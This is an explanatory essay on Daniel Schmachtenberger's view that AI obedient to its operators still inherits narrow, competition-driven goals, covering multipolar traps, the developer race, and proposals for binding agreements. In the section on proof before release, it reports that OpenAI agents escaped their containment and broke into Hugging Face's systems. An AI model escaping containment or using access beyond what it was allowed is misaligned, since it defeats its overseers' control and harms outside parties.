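# Daniel Schmachtenberger on why aligning AI to its operators does not solve the problem

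## The ideas Schmachtenberger brought to AI before 2023

Daniel Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher whose main subject is catastrophic risk, meaning how a civilisation might wreck itself and whether people could organise themselves well enough to avoid it. In podcast conversations in 2023 and 2024, he turned to artificial intelligence and argued that an AI which does exactly what its developers or users want could still do great harm, because competition shapes what those people want. Much of AI safety research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Schmachtenberger argues that succeeding at this would not be enough, though he does not dismiss the work and takes seriously the danger of a machine that escapes human control.

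He built the argument from ideas he had held for years. Helena's short profile, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, lists among his interests existential risk, the decay of institutions and collective action problems, in which people fail to cooperate even though all of them would gain from it. The writer Charles Eisenstein (2019) introduced his interview with Schmachtenberger as a talk about exponential technology, social processes that destroy their own foundations, and the need for "non-rivalrous" systems. Schmachtenberger is also a founding member of the Consilience Project, a publication of the non-profit Civilization Research Institute. *About the Project* lists him under strategy and credits every article to the whole team, so the Project's papers are more reliable evidence of the views he shares with his colleagues than of his own wording.

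Schmachtenberger's views on AI come mostly from recorded conversations, and his wording varies between them. The fullest early source is *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a three-and-a-half-hour conversation from May 2023 with Nate Hagens, an educator who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*. The two review ideas from five earlier talks before discussing AI. Transcripts of such talks should be read with care. *The Jim Rutt Show*, another podcast on which he has appeared several times, published one of his interviews with a warning that neither host nor guest had revised the text. He also speaks from memory, and tells Hagens that GPT-3 reached 100 million users in about six weeks when he plainly means ChatGPT. He says he is not an AI expert, which matters more for his remarks about how AI systems work than for his older ideas about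 people and institutions.

### Aligned to whom

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, told a newspaper that alignment means ensuring that AI systems are "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Dai quotes this in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, alongside a definition by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI: the AI is trying to do what a given human wants it to do. Christiano's definition extends beyond the builders Bostrom mentions to anyone who gives the instructions. Together the two definitions amount to *technical alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its operators intend. An operator is whoever directs the system, whether the company that builds it or the firm, government or person using it.

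Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming company Twitch and was very briefly chief executive of OpenAI, told McKenzie in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025), "You can't simply be aligned." He compares being aligned to being connected, because both require something to be aligned or connected to.

Once someone specifies what an AI is aligned to, we can ask whether the operators' goals are any good, a question technical alignment does not answer. Dai observes that leaving this question out makes the problem much more tractable, something engineers can at least partly solve. But she also notes that a bad actor may have bad intentions, and that the definition assumes the intention is clear and undisputed. Schmachtenberger worries about bad actors too, but he is more interested in what happens when ordinary operators with respectable goals get what they asked for.

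### Narrow goals

A goal is *narrow*, in his sense, when it counts only some people, only a few measures or only a short time, so that someone can meet it by harming whatever it leaves out. Economists call such a harm an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the one who acts. A factory owner creates one by emptying waste into a river and leaving the town downstream to pay for clean water.

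In his conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger gives the example of an organisation, perhaps part of the United Nations, whose job is to end world hunger. Its managers report how many people they have fed, and both next year's budget and their own reappointment depend on that number. Fertilisers and pesticides raise the harvest, so more people are fed. They can also damage topsoil, kill pollinating insects and wash down rivers into the sea, where the surplus nutrients create dead zones, areas with too little oxygen for most animals. The managers' reports don't include this damage. A manager who worries about it and uses less of these chemicals will feed fewer people this year, lose budget and eventually be replaced by someone who worries less, so the damage can continue without anyone being malicious or even careless.

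The example is invented and proves less than it may seem to. Feeding hungry people might well be worth losing some soil, and a government can assign the soil to another department. Schmachtenberger answers that dividing up the work is part of the problem. He grants that specialists get more done, but each department is then judged by its own measure and has good reason to neglect the others. The example is more persuasive about the role of capability. People with hand tools cannot poison a sea, however badly their targets are chosen. As people get better at hitting a target, they can do more damage to what it omits.

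### Multipolar traps

The hunger agency could widen its goal to include the soil, and a mining company could widen its goal to include the river, but Schmachtenberger thinks competitors can seldom do this alone because of the *multipolar trap*, a situation in which each competitor's best move leaves all of them worse off. The classic statement of the idea is *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), which takes the nickname Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for states of affairs that everyone hates and everyone helps to keep going.

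In one of his cases, a thousand fish farms share a lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste cuts every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner installs one, each farm earns $700 a month.

Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and his own waste costs him $1, so he makes $999 while everyone else makes $699. With *k* farms polluting, a polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. Whatever the others do, an owner gains $299 by switching off and costs the other 999 farms $999 between them. Once four hundred owners have switched off, the polluters earn $600, less than the $700 they earned when everybody filtered, and the farms with filters earn $300. At seven hundred, the farms with filters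 earn nothing. At a thousand, all the farms are back to zero, and an owner who turned his filter on again by himself would lose $299 a month. A voluntary pact does not solve this, because each owner does best by staying out while the others sign.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume perfectly selfish people, and that relaxing the assumption even slightly makes the outlook far better. The objection has some force in the lake example. If nine owners in ten kept their filters on out of decency, those nine would still earn $600 each. Decent owners do much worse where a cheat can use his extra money to ruin his neighbours or buy them up, and most of Schmachtenberger's own cases are of that kind. He tells Hagens that a firm that paid the true environmental cost of its materials would price itself out of the market, so either every firm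 pays or none can.

He thinks such traps can be escaped. He reads the Jewish Sabbath as a law against one. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead, and before long everyone else has to do the same to keep up. Requiring everybody to take the same day off removes that advantage. The lake also needs a rule that somebody can enforce.

### Tools that rivals have to adopt

Much of the competition that concerns him is over technology. The Consilience Project set out the theory in *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022), which Schmachtenberger later mentioned to Hagens as a paper "we wrote". The paper opposes the familiar view that tools are neither good nor bad and that everything depends on what people do with them.

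The Project argues that a new tool gives an advantage to those who adopt it early. Rivals without it fall behind, so they adopt it too, and its use becomes "effectively obligatory". Smartphones, for example, were optional at first and not so different from other telephones. Once they had spread through social life, not having one became a serious handicap.

Using the tool then changes what people care about. The bathroom scale gave households an accurate figure for body weight, and many people came to judge their health by that figure, although doctors have better measures. Satellite navigation gets drivers where they are going but weakens their sense of direction, and the designers of these tools intended neither effect.

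The paper's most sweeping example is the plough, which gave early farmers the easier work they wanted and enough surplus food to feel safe. But ploughing with animals meant beating an ox all day, and in the Project's account, people who did that found it hard to keep worshipping the animal's spirit. Religions that saw spirits in nature gave way to religions centred on gods, and people came to believe that their role was to control nature rather than be part of it.

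In the conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger also describes cultures that refused the plough. Their members hunt the buffalo but protect its young, and expect their own bodies to become grass for later herds. Because they will not castrate an animal and walk behind it with a whip, they do without the plough and the large surplus of calories it brings. Their population grows more slowly, they suffer more in hard seasons, and they lose conflicts with neighbours who plough. Their values disappear because they are defeated, not because anyone has persuaded them to give those values up.

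He calls this a thought experiment and says it did not happen exactly this way anywhere. His historical example is Tibet. China's arrival ended Tibetan culture as it had been, but he denies this shows that Tibetans had been leading less fulfilling lives.

The claim in the paper's title, that technology is not value-neutral, is hardly controversial among specialists. Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology widely reject the neutral view, though he finds it unclear whether talk of values in technology is a figure of speech or a substantive factual claim. It is fair to ask the same about the paper's history of the plough. The paper links the plough to the mentality of the industrial revolution in a single paragraph, with little evidence that the plough made the difference rather than something else that came with settled farming.

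The point about compulsion is stronger because it doesn't require a theory of values inside objects. It is conditional, though, as Schmachtenberger himself says that people who refuse a tool lose when they get into rivalry with people who have it or something comparable. The Amish, whom he mentions as an extreme case of turning technology down, have lasted for generations inside a country whose government protects them from conquest. His argument is therefore strongest for armies and for companies in markets where the loser goes out of business, and weaker for households and for communities that have a protector.

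The Project recommends "axiological design", in which engineers treat a product's effects on minds and societies as constraints from the outset. This remedy fits poorly with the preceding argument, because a company that delays a product to study its effects on people is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. The Project also mentions legal regulation but puts design first. Schmachtenberger, speaking for himself in 2023, put more weight on agreements that bind every competitor.

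### The metacrisis

The Consilience Project uses the word *metacrisis* for today's interconnected problems, including ecological damage, geopolitical instability and fragile supply chains, and for the common dynamics that produce them. Many people would agree that these problems interact, but the distinctive claim is that they share causes. Schmachtenberger thinks those causes are narrow goals and the traps that keep them narrow.

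Hagens had reached a similar view through energy and money. He describes the world economy as a *superorganism*, a growth-seeking whole that nobody steers. Families, firms and nations organise themselves around profit, and together they need ever more energy, materials and technology. He argues that lending at interest adds to the pressure, because banks create the money for the loan but not for the interest, so the economy has to keep growing to pay it.

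Hagens and Schmachtenberger differ slightly about the root cause. Hagens thinks it is the compulsion to grow, but Schmachtenberger told him that growth is a by-product. Someone gathers a little extra wealth or weaponry to be safer. His rivals are now less safe by comparison, so they gather more, and he has to respond. Each pursues his own goal and a general ability to reach future goals, and none of them chose the overall growth that results. The difference affects what one would do about the problem, because a state that stopped pursuing growth would still have rivals. Schmachtenberger also notes that environmental harm and narrow goals marked communist and feudal societies as well as capitalist ones. He later described the market itself as a superintelligence already at work.

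He concludes from this shared cause that the underlying drivers "over-determine failure". Preventing a catastrophe from AI would not prevent one from engineered organisms, and protecting fish stocks would not protect soil or reduce nitrogen runoff. He says that dealing with each risk separately gains only a tiny bit of time.

This seems too strong as a general rule. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without replacing the market or the nation state. Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that the same pressures kept causing other damage. But rival states did escape a multipolar trap by negotiating a treaty over one class of product, which suggests that problems with a common cause can sometimes be solved one at a time.

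## The argument of 2023: an obedient AI inherits its operators' goals

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Schmachtenberger talked about AI with Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who hosts a podcast about competition. The page for the recording, Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, lists chapters on how Moloch drives AI development and on the risks that come before AGI, artificial general intelligence, which means an AI that can pursue goals across all or most domains. He covered much of the same ground with Hagens in May. That conversation has the fuller argument, though he makes it in pieces, some of them about two hours in and the rest near the end. Put in order, it runs as follows:

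1. People build an AI to serve the goals of their organisation.
2. Profit, elections and military rivalry keep those goals narrow.
3. The better an AI becomes at pursuing a narrow goal, the more harm it does to whatever the goal leaves out.
4. So only a group whose own goal is "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could safely build increasingly general AI.

None of these steps involves a machine that disobeys.

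### From the organisation's goals to the machine's

In the transcript from The Great Simplification, Hagens asks whether the AI itself is after profit, or only the people who control it. Schmachtenberger answers that an AI has whatever objective its programmers give it, but the programmers work for an organisation. A military laboratory wants national security, a listed company wants profit, and a university group may want to advance its field. Although nobody programs a chatbot to raise the share price, its makers decide what it should be good at, who may use it and when to release it, and in a company those decisions depend on what will be profitable.

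He gives Hagens several reasons why the goals stay narrow. Directors of a listed company have a duty to seek profit for shareholders. If the company does damage, it pays the fine and the directors usually pay nothing, so fines become a cost of doing business. He also says "we get all the opportunities and all the risks" because of a kind of selection among inventors. One team sees the promise of a new technology and hurries to sell it, while another spends its time and money looking for harm. The hasty team gets the early users and the revenue, and can then lobby over how the law treats the product. If the cautious team decides that nobody should build the technology, it earns nothing and has no influence. If it finds a safe way to build it, it has spent its money on safety and reaches the market late.

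Schmachtenberger overstates directors' legal duty to pursue profit. American courts give them wide discretion over how to pursue it, and a board can legally turn down a harmful product. But the board can't stop a rival from selling the same product, so the selection effect would remain even if every director were legally free to refuse.

### Two developers

An invented example shows why obedience does not help here. Companies A and B are developing AI, and each can be careful or fast. Being careful means holding back a release to look for harm to outsiders. In the table, A's result comes before B's, and higher numbers are better for the company.

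| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A therefore gains a point by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this multipolar trap, both go fast and get 2, although both could have had 3 by being careful.

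Suppose each company now has an AI that follows every instruction perfectly, and this gives both companies an extra point in all four cases. They get 4 each if both are careful and 3 each if both are fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. Each company still gains a point by going fast, whatever the other does, and an obedient AI will help an owner who wants to win the race.

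Obedience could even make the race more attractive. A company may hold back partly because it fears that a rushed AI will turn against it. Perfect obedience removes that fear, so fast companies would gain more from it than careful ones. If obedience raised the payoff of a race from 2 each to more than 3, the companies would no longer want an agreement to slow down. Outsiders, whose losses are not in the table, would bear all the harm.

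A penalty of more than one point for going fast would end the trap. With a penalty of 1.5 in the original table, a company that goes fast gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so being careful is better in both cases. A reward of the same size for being careful would work equally well.

Fear of disaster is less reliable. If a race would ruin both companies, so that each gets 0, a company facing a fast rival does better by being careful. But a company facing a careful rival still gets 4 by going fast, so each hopes the other will give way. Schmachtenberger compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which a state that strikes first is also destroyed. That amounts to cutting the payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 4 to below 3. Two careful companies would then have no reason to speed up. But each would still go fast if it expected the other to, so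 they would need a way to trust or check each other.

### Whose goal, and which goal

Early in his conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger asks "for whom?" of any goal that people call an improvement. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit ask a similar question about AI in *Aligned with Whom*. They separate the direct goals of a system's operator from social goals, which include the system's effects on everyone else.

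For example, an employer can replace its staff with an AI that does exactly what the employer wants. The AI's obedience doesn't protect the staff, because they were never among the people giving it instructions. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that AI might also do the new jobs that people often expect to appear, as they did after earlier inventions, and that the change could take perhaps three years, whereas the industrial revolution took about sixty.

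Even if more people had a say, including workers, neighbours and perhaps everyone, Schmachtenberger would still ask what goal they should give to something so capable. He thinks no list of measures would be adequate, and adapts a line from the *Tao Te Ching*: "The metric set that is definable is not the right metric set." A government could raise its gross domestic product through war and addiction. If it added measures of inequality, carbon emissions and a hundred other things, an AI could still damage living things outside the list to improve the scores.

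Suppose an AI manages land for a company that measures only its grain harvest. A less capable AI drains the marsh that is easy to drain, and a more capable one finds a way to drain the rest. If the company starts measuring marsh too, the AI increases the harvest in other ways, perhaps by removing hedges or pumping groundwater. Each new protection moves the damage to something the company still doesn't measure.

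Premise 3 holds in this example because grain and marsh compete for the same land. It fails when achieving the goal depends on something the goal leaves out. Next year's harvest needs good soil, so a more capable AI that planned decades ahead would look after the soil without being told to. The company could also ask for only 500 tonnes of grain instead of as much as possible. Schmachtenberger would probably welcome that, since he tells Hagens that optimisation is "the wrong framework" for thinking about everything that matters. He uses *wisdom* to mean the ability to see what a chosen set of goals and measures leaves out, and to hold back accordingly.

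His own goal has a similar difficulty. "The thriving of all life in perpetuity" does not settle what to do about wolves and deer, or whether to wipe out the malaria parasite. If he means it as an attitude rather than a formula, it is hard to see how an outsider could check whether a group of developers had it, and any company could sincerely say that it did. He says only that a group with the right goal could "possibly, possibly" build a safe system, and would at least have no incentive to build a harmful one.

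### The market as a superintelligence

In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Schmachtenberger told Boeree that the economy already behaves like this, with capital in place of paperclips. He described people to Hagens as the hardware on which the economy runs. The market pays some of them to find new ways to "turn the world into dollars" and others to exploit what the first group finds.

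In May 2023, Schmachtenberger said that they had yet to settle whether the whole market counts as a superintelligence. In a later conversation on The Great Simplification (2024), he traced the drive further back than markets. Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan used armies to win resources, then used those resources to build bigger armies. Schmachtenberger described money as an extraordinarily efficient way of turning power into more power, and thought that AI might one day replace it.

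In the same conversation, Schmachtenberger illustrated what prices leave out with PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that hardly break down in nature. He put the industry's size at $30 billion to $40 billion a year and the cost of removing each year's output from the environment at $16 trillion, at least 400 times as much. These are rough numbers that he passed on from colleagues. The $16 trillion also measures the cost of cleanup, not the harm, and making less of the chemicals would be far cheaper than filtering them out of the rain. Still, the price of PFAS includes hardly any of the cleanup cost.

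The comparison with a paperclip machine is flawed because the machine has one objective, whereas a market consists of millions of people who want different things, and one firm's profit is often another's expense. Nobody plans for the whole market, which is one reason markets have crashes that hurt almost everyone in them. Large collective systems need not be harmful either. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl also describes corporations, governments and religions as superintelligent, but he means that they help large communities achieve what individuals could not. His example is kaizen, a practice in Japanese factories after the Second World War in which managers told workers enough about the whole production process for them to improve their own part of it.

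Voters and courts can also change what a market rewards, but the politicians who are supposed to correct the market are competing too. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had compared superintelligent AI to capitalism. In his reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander agrees that capitalism rewards making money regardless of much of what people value, but adds that politics rewards electability just as relentlessly. Schmachtenberger made a related point in 2024, saying that a law that costs an industry money also gives it a reason to hire more lobbyists and get the law changed back.

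Leaded petrol, his example of late regulation, gives some support to both sides. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Governments took almost a century to get rid of something that damaged children's brains, but the bans have held. It seems fair to say that markets favour what people can sell over what nobody owns, and that governments often correct this late. His argument depends only on this, not on calling the market a superintelligence.

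### Why he calls AI an accelerant

Schmachtenberger thinks it is a mistake to list AI as a separate danger beside pandemics and pollution. He calls it "an accelerant to all of them", because people will use it to pursue the goals that are already causing the damage. He makes an exception for an AGI that escapes human control and follows its own goals, the danger most associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

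His reason is that AI is useful for nearly everything. Military planners call a technology *dual-use* when it has both civilian and military applications, as rockets do, but Schmachtenberger calls AI *omni-use*. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help someone design a drone or alter a microbe. It can also help with propaganda, finance and the design of better chips for AI. A company might train a system on chemical data to find new medicines, and someone else could use the same ability to find poisons. A program that makes supply chains more efficient could help a terrorist work out where to break them. A company that builds a tool for a good purpose therefore also makes it easier for everyone else to pursue their own purposes.

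His mining example involves an ordinary company rather than a terrorist. Some deposits stay in the ground because the metal would sell for less than it costs to extract. Suppose copper sells for $9,000 a tonne and one deposit costs $9,500 a tonne to mine. If AI cuts the cost by a tenth, to $8,550, the company can make $450 on every tonne, so it opens the mine and clears the forest above it. The AI has done just what the company wanted. If the company also had to pay $1,000 a tonne for the environmental damage, its costs would rise to $9,550 a tonne and it would not open the mine.

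Using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use, because each use becomes cheaper. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*. Hagens says that energy efficiency has improved by 36 per cent since 1990 while energy use has grown by 63 per cent. These figures fit the paradox but do not prove it, because the world's population also grew by about half over roughly the same period. In 2024, Schmachtenberger argued that AI's electricity use is the smaller part of its environmental effect. He was more worried about cheaper extraction and growth in the whole economy. In his view, renewable energy has not solved this, because the world has added it to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. He suggested a rule requiring a megawatt of fossil-fuel power to be shut down for every new megawatt of renewable power.

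AI could also speed up helpful work, and Schmachtenberger gives many examples, including cancer treatments, better batteries and sensors that find leaks in gas pipelines. He expects the harmful uses to outweigh the helpful ones because companies build the most powerful systems and sell them largely to other companies. The accelerant claim therefore depends on premise 2. He acknowledges that if a government changed which activities are profitable, AI would speed up different ones.

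### Safe products from narrow goals

The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 3. Boeing and Airbus aim to make money, not to help all life thrive, yet flying in an airliner is one of the safest ways to travel. Regulators have to approve a new model before it carries passengers, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines don't want aircraft with a bad record. Drug companies also have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and works before they can sell it. Schmachtenberger also needs the premise that nobody could constrain the builders of general AI in a similar way.

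He argued in 2024 that developers should have to prove an AI system is safe before they release it, because regulation usually comes after the harm, as it did with lead, and AI might do harm that nobody can reverse. Regulators already require something close to this for aircraft and medicines. His argument is a good reason to treat AI the same way, but it does not show that developers must first adopt a different goal.

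The aircraft example is less reassuring than it looks, though. Safety rules protect passengers very well but have done much less about the carbon dioxide that airliners emit, so emissions continue to cause harm. Competition can also weaken the rules. Boeing rushed the 737 Max to market to compete with a new Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators around the world grounded it.

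Schmachtenberger has a better reply. He tells Hagens that a government can stop logging companies from cutting down a national forest, however much they want the timber, because it has more force than they do. No authority has that kind of power over rival states, and each state fears that if it holds back, another will deploy the technology first. Together with premises 1 to 3, this supports a more limited conclusion than his, that nobody can count on developers with narrow goals to build general AI safely while states compete without an enforceable agreement. States could in principle make such an agreement out of self-interest alone.

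The reply also assumes that, within a country, the government is the one that wants limits. In a 2026 dispute in the United States, the company wanted them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A federal court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation,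 under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both operators of Claude, and making it more obedient would not have settled which of them it should obey. The surveillance limit was narrow in Schmachtenberger's sense, since it covered only Americans. The Pentagon's position fits what he says about military rivalry. Anthropic's position is harder to fit into premise 2, because the company insisted on limiting how a customer used its product and got into a costly fight with its own government.

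## The race between developers and his way out of it, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and still keep building more capable models to keep up with its competitors. Schmachtenberger thinks people often join that race because of good intentions, and that developers rarely leave it for the same reason.

### Why careful people race

In May 2023, Schmachtenberger and Hagens discussed a selection effect among inventors, in which the hasty gain money and influence while those who study the risks "run tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to". Nobody can foresee every effect of an invention, so a hasty developer can always say afterwards that nobody could have known. Schmachtenberger thinks people use this as a reason not to look for harm, although they could forecast it much better than they do.

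Some developers see the risks and race anyway. When he and Hagens returned to AI in June 2024, Schmachtenberger described how the founders of AI companies justify this. They reason that nobody can stop AGI, because nobody can stop everyone from building it, and certainly not China. They think whoever builds it first may be able to control it, and would then control nearly everything else. If nobody can control it, the winner is no worse off than if a rival had built it. Each founder also expects to do less harm with it than the others would. So each concludes that he should build it first, and that almost any damage along the way is worth it.

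Schmachtenberger called this the most extreme case he had seen of motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. He said that every founder names himself as the right person, and none says that a rival is better qualified and goes to help. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who think a rival is better qualified join that rival instead of founding a company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI did promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to assist it instead, but such a promise requires little until a rival is clearly ahead.

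He is more convincing when he disputes that the race is inevitable. If every leading developer believes nobody can stop AGI, none of them will put much effort into an agreement, and their belief helps to bring about what they predict. Schmachtenberger thinks the leaders are best placed to offer a truce, because rivals who expect to lose have good reason to accept it, while nobody needs to accept one from a competitor who is far behind. He suspects the leaders call the race unstoppable because they hope to win it.

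### Two safety projects that became competitors

His main examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. As he tells it, OpenAI began as a non-profit devoted to safety, partly because its founders worried about the lead of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then became a commercial competitor. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, decided that they had to build powerful models to test them, and took $300 million from Google to do so. By 2024, he could add Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had started a company to build superintelligence. Schmachtenberger repeated a joke from the field that the fastest way to accelerate AI risk is to start an AI safety organisation.

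He made an important error in 2023 when he called OpenAI a "wholly-owned subsidiary of Microsoft", which it has never been. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, but OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the business. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and started with about 26 per cent of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27 per cent. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

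The mistake matters because a non-profit board with no duty to shareholders ought to be able to slow a company down. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board had complained about his candour and did not cite safety, so the episode doesn't show whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It does suggest that formal control gives a board little power when employees and investors can take the work elsewhere.

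Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and is now its chief executive, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which competition spreads good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the policy. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

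Schmachtenberger's account leaves this mechanism out. He usually describes competition as putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, but companies compete for staff as well as customers, and many of the best researchers care about safety. The effect may be limited, though. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a company will copy a rival's policy only if it would give up less by copying than by losing the recruits. A company gives up little by publishing a safety report but much more by leaving a powerful new model idle for two or three months, and Amodei wants a law to require the delay.

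### Agreement, verification and enforcement

Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2023 that "agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap". An agreement within a country can become a law that the police can enforce, but an agreement between countries requires each government to know whether the other is secretly breaking it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapon but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret programme. In the earlier example of two AI companies, going fast gained a company one point, and a penalty of 1.5 points removed the temptation, assuming every cheat was caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the average penalty is 0.75 points, which is less than the gain from cheating. To deter cheating, inspectors would need to catch more than two in three cheats, or the penalty would have to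 be higher.

Developers train large AI models on many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than the few flasks needed to grow germs. But inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a known data centre was doing, or whether its owner had found a way to get the same result with fewer chips. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and says that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whether or not its competitors do.

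Schmachtenberger is sure that rival powers could come to trust such an agreement, but he does not say how. In 2024 he said that the agreements they usually make are shams, which both sides expect to break while spying on each other. He wants them to make a real one, and to work out what each would need to trust that the other was not building automated AI weapons. He complains that the world spends huge sums on arms races and almost nothing on learning how to stop them.

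An agreement to hold back the most powerful AI would still have drawbacks. Patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have found, inspectors might steal trade or military secrets, and the United States would give up some of its lead. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can reasonably reject such an agreement. Schmachtenberger needs to convince them that the race is dangerous before they will want a way out of it.

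### The third attractor

In mathematics, an *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into. Schmachtenberger sees two bad ones ahead. If rival powers stay independent and unbound, their traps lead to catastrophe. If one power becomes strong enough to bind them all, nobody can check it, and its mistakes or corruption affect everyone. He told Hagens in 2024 that AI makes this second outcome, tyranny, more feasible. Past despots could not read every letter or watch every cellar, but an AI can search everyone's messages and satellite images, and can even track someone's movements around a room from reflected Wi-Fi signals.

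The choice may be less stark than this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in many countries without governing any of them, and an agency that counted AI chips would not have to read anyone's messages. The IAEA's record also supports part of his worry, because inspectors cannot make a determined state comply. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

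His *third attractor* is a stable future that avoids both outcomes. He wants a new way for large numbers of people to make decisions together, one that is wiser than today's markets and democracies, can coordinate the whole world against catastrophe, and has its own checks and balances. AI would help people run it but would not rule them. He compares this to printing's role in democracy, and says nobody founding a democracy today would copy the arrangements of 1776. Founders today might use AI to gather citizens' views, use cryptography to show where information came from, and let people vote from home, if voting was still the right method. He also believes wisdom comes more easily in small groups whose members know one another, and hopes such tools could extend it to larger groups.

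Taiwan has tried one modest version of this approach, consulting citizens with Polis, a program that groups people by their opinions and finds statements that opposing groups both accept. Polis helped with rules for Uber, where the government was ready to listen and could enforce the result, but it could not make two rival armies give up a weapon.

He leaves most of the new system's design open. He does not say who would belong to it, how it would settle disagreements, or what it would do about a state that refused to join. When Hagens asked whether to begin by making powerful people wiser, Schmachtenberger responded by asking whether to give wise people more power, give powerful people more wisdom, or try to give larger groups more of both. He didn't choose, and near the end he admitted that putting any of it into practice was "a real, real tricky thing".

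He also doesn't say who would judge whether a goal is wise, or by what right. If a council of wise people could overrule everyone else, it would be the unchecked central power that he fears. If voters chose the council, its members would have to win elections, which he counts among the pressures that keep goals narrow. Courts and central banks offer a partial answer, since elected governments appoint their members for long terms and limit what they may decide. But those bodies get their authority from a state, and he needs a body that rival states would all accept.

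### Proof before release

His most specific proposal is to put the burden of proof on developers before release. In the 2024 conversation, he limits it to cases where a technology's effects are truly uncertain and there is a non-trivial chance that it will cause irreversible, catastrophic harm. He calls it ridiculous to be for or against AI as a whole.

Schmachtenberger can't mean proof in the strict sense. He told Hagens in 2023 that nobody can prove they have thought of everything, so a regulator who demanded such proof would never approve anything. Drug regulators ask for trials of a certain size and accept some remaining risk. An AI regulator would need a comparable standard, but he doesn't suggest one or say who would do the testing.

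A check before release could also come too late. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. Developers also use new models, whether or not they sell them, to help build the next ones. To do what Schmachtenberger wants, a rule would therefore have to cover some training and internal use as well as release.

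### What the developers asked for in 2026

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies made Schmachtenberger's argument about the race. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the request was limited. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

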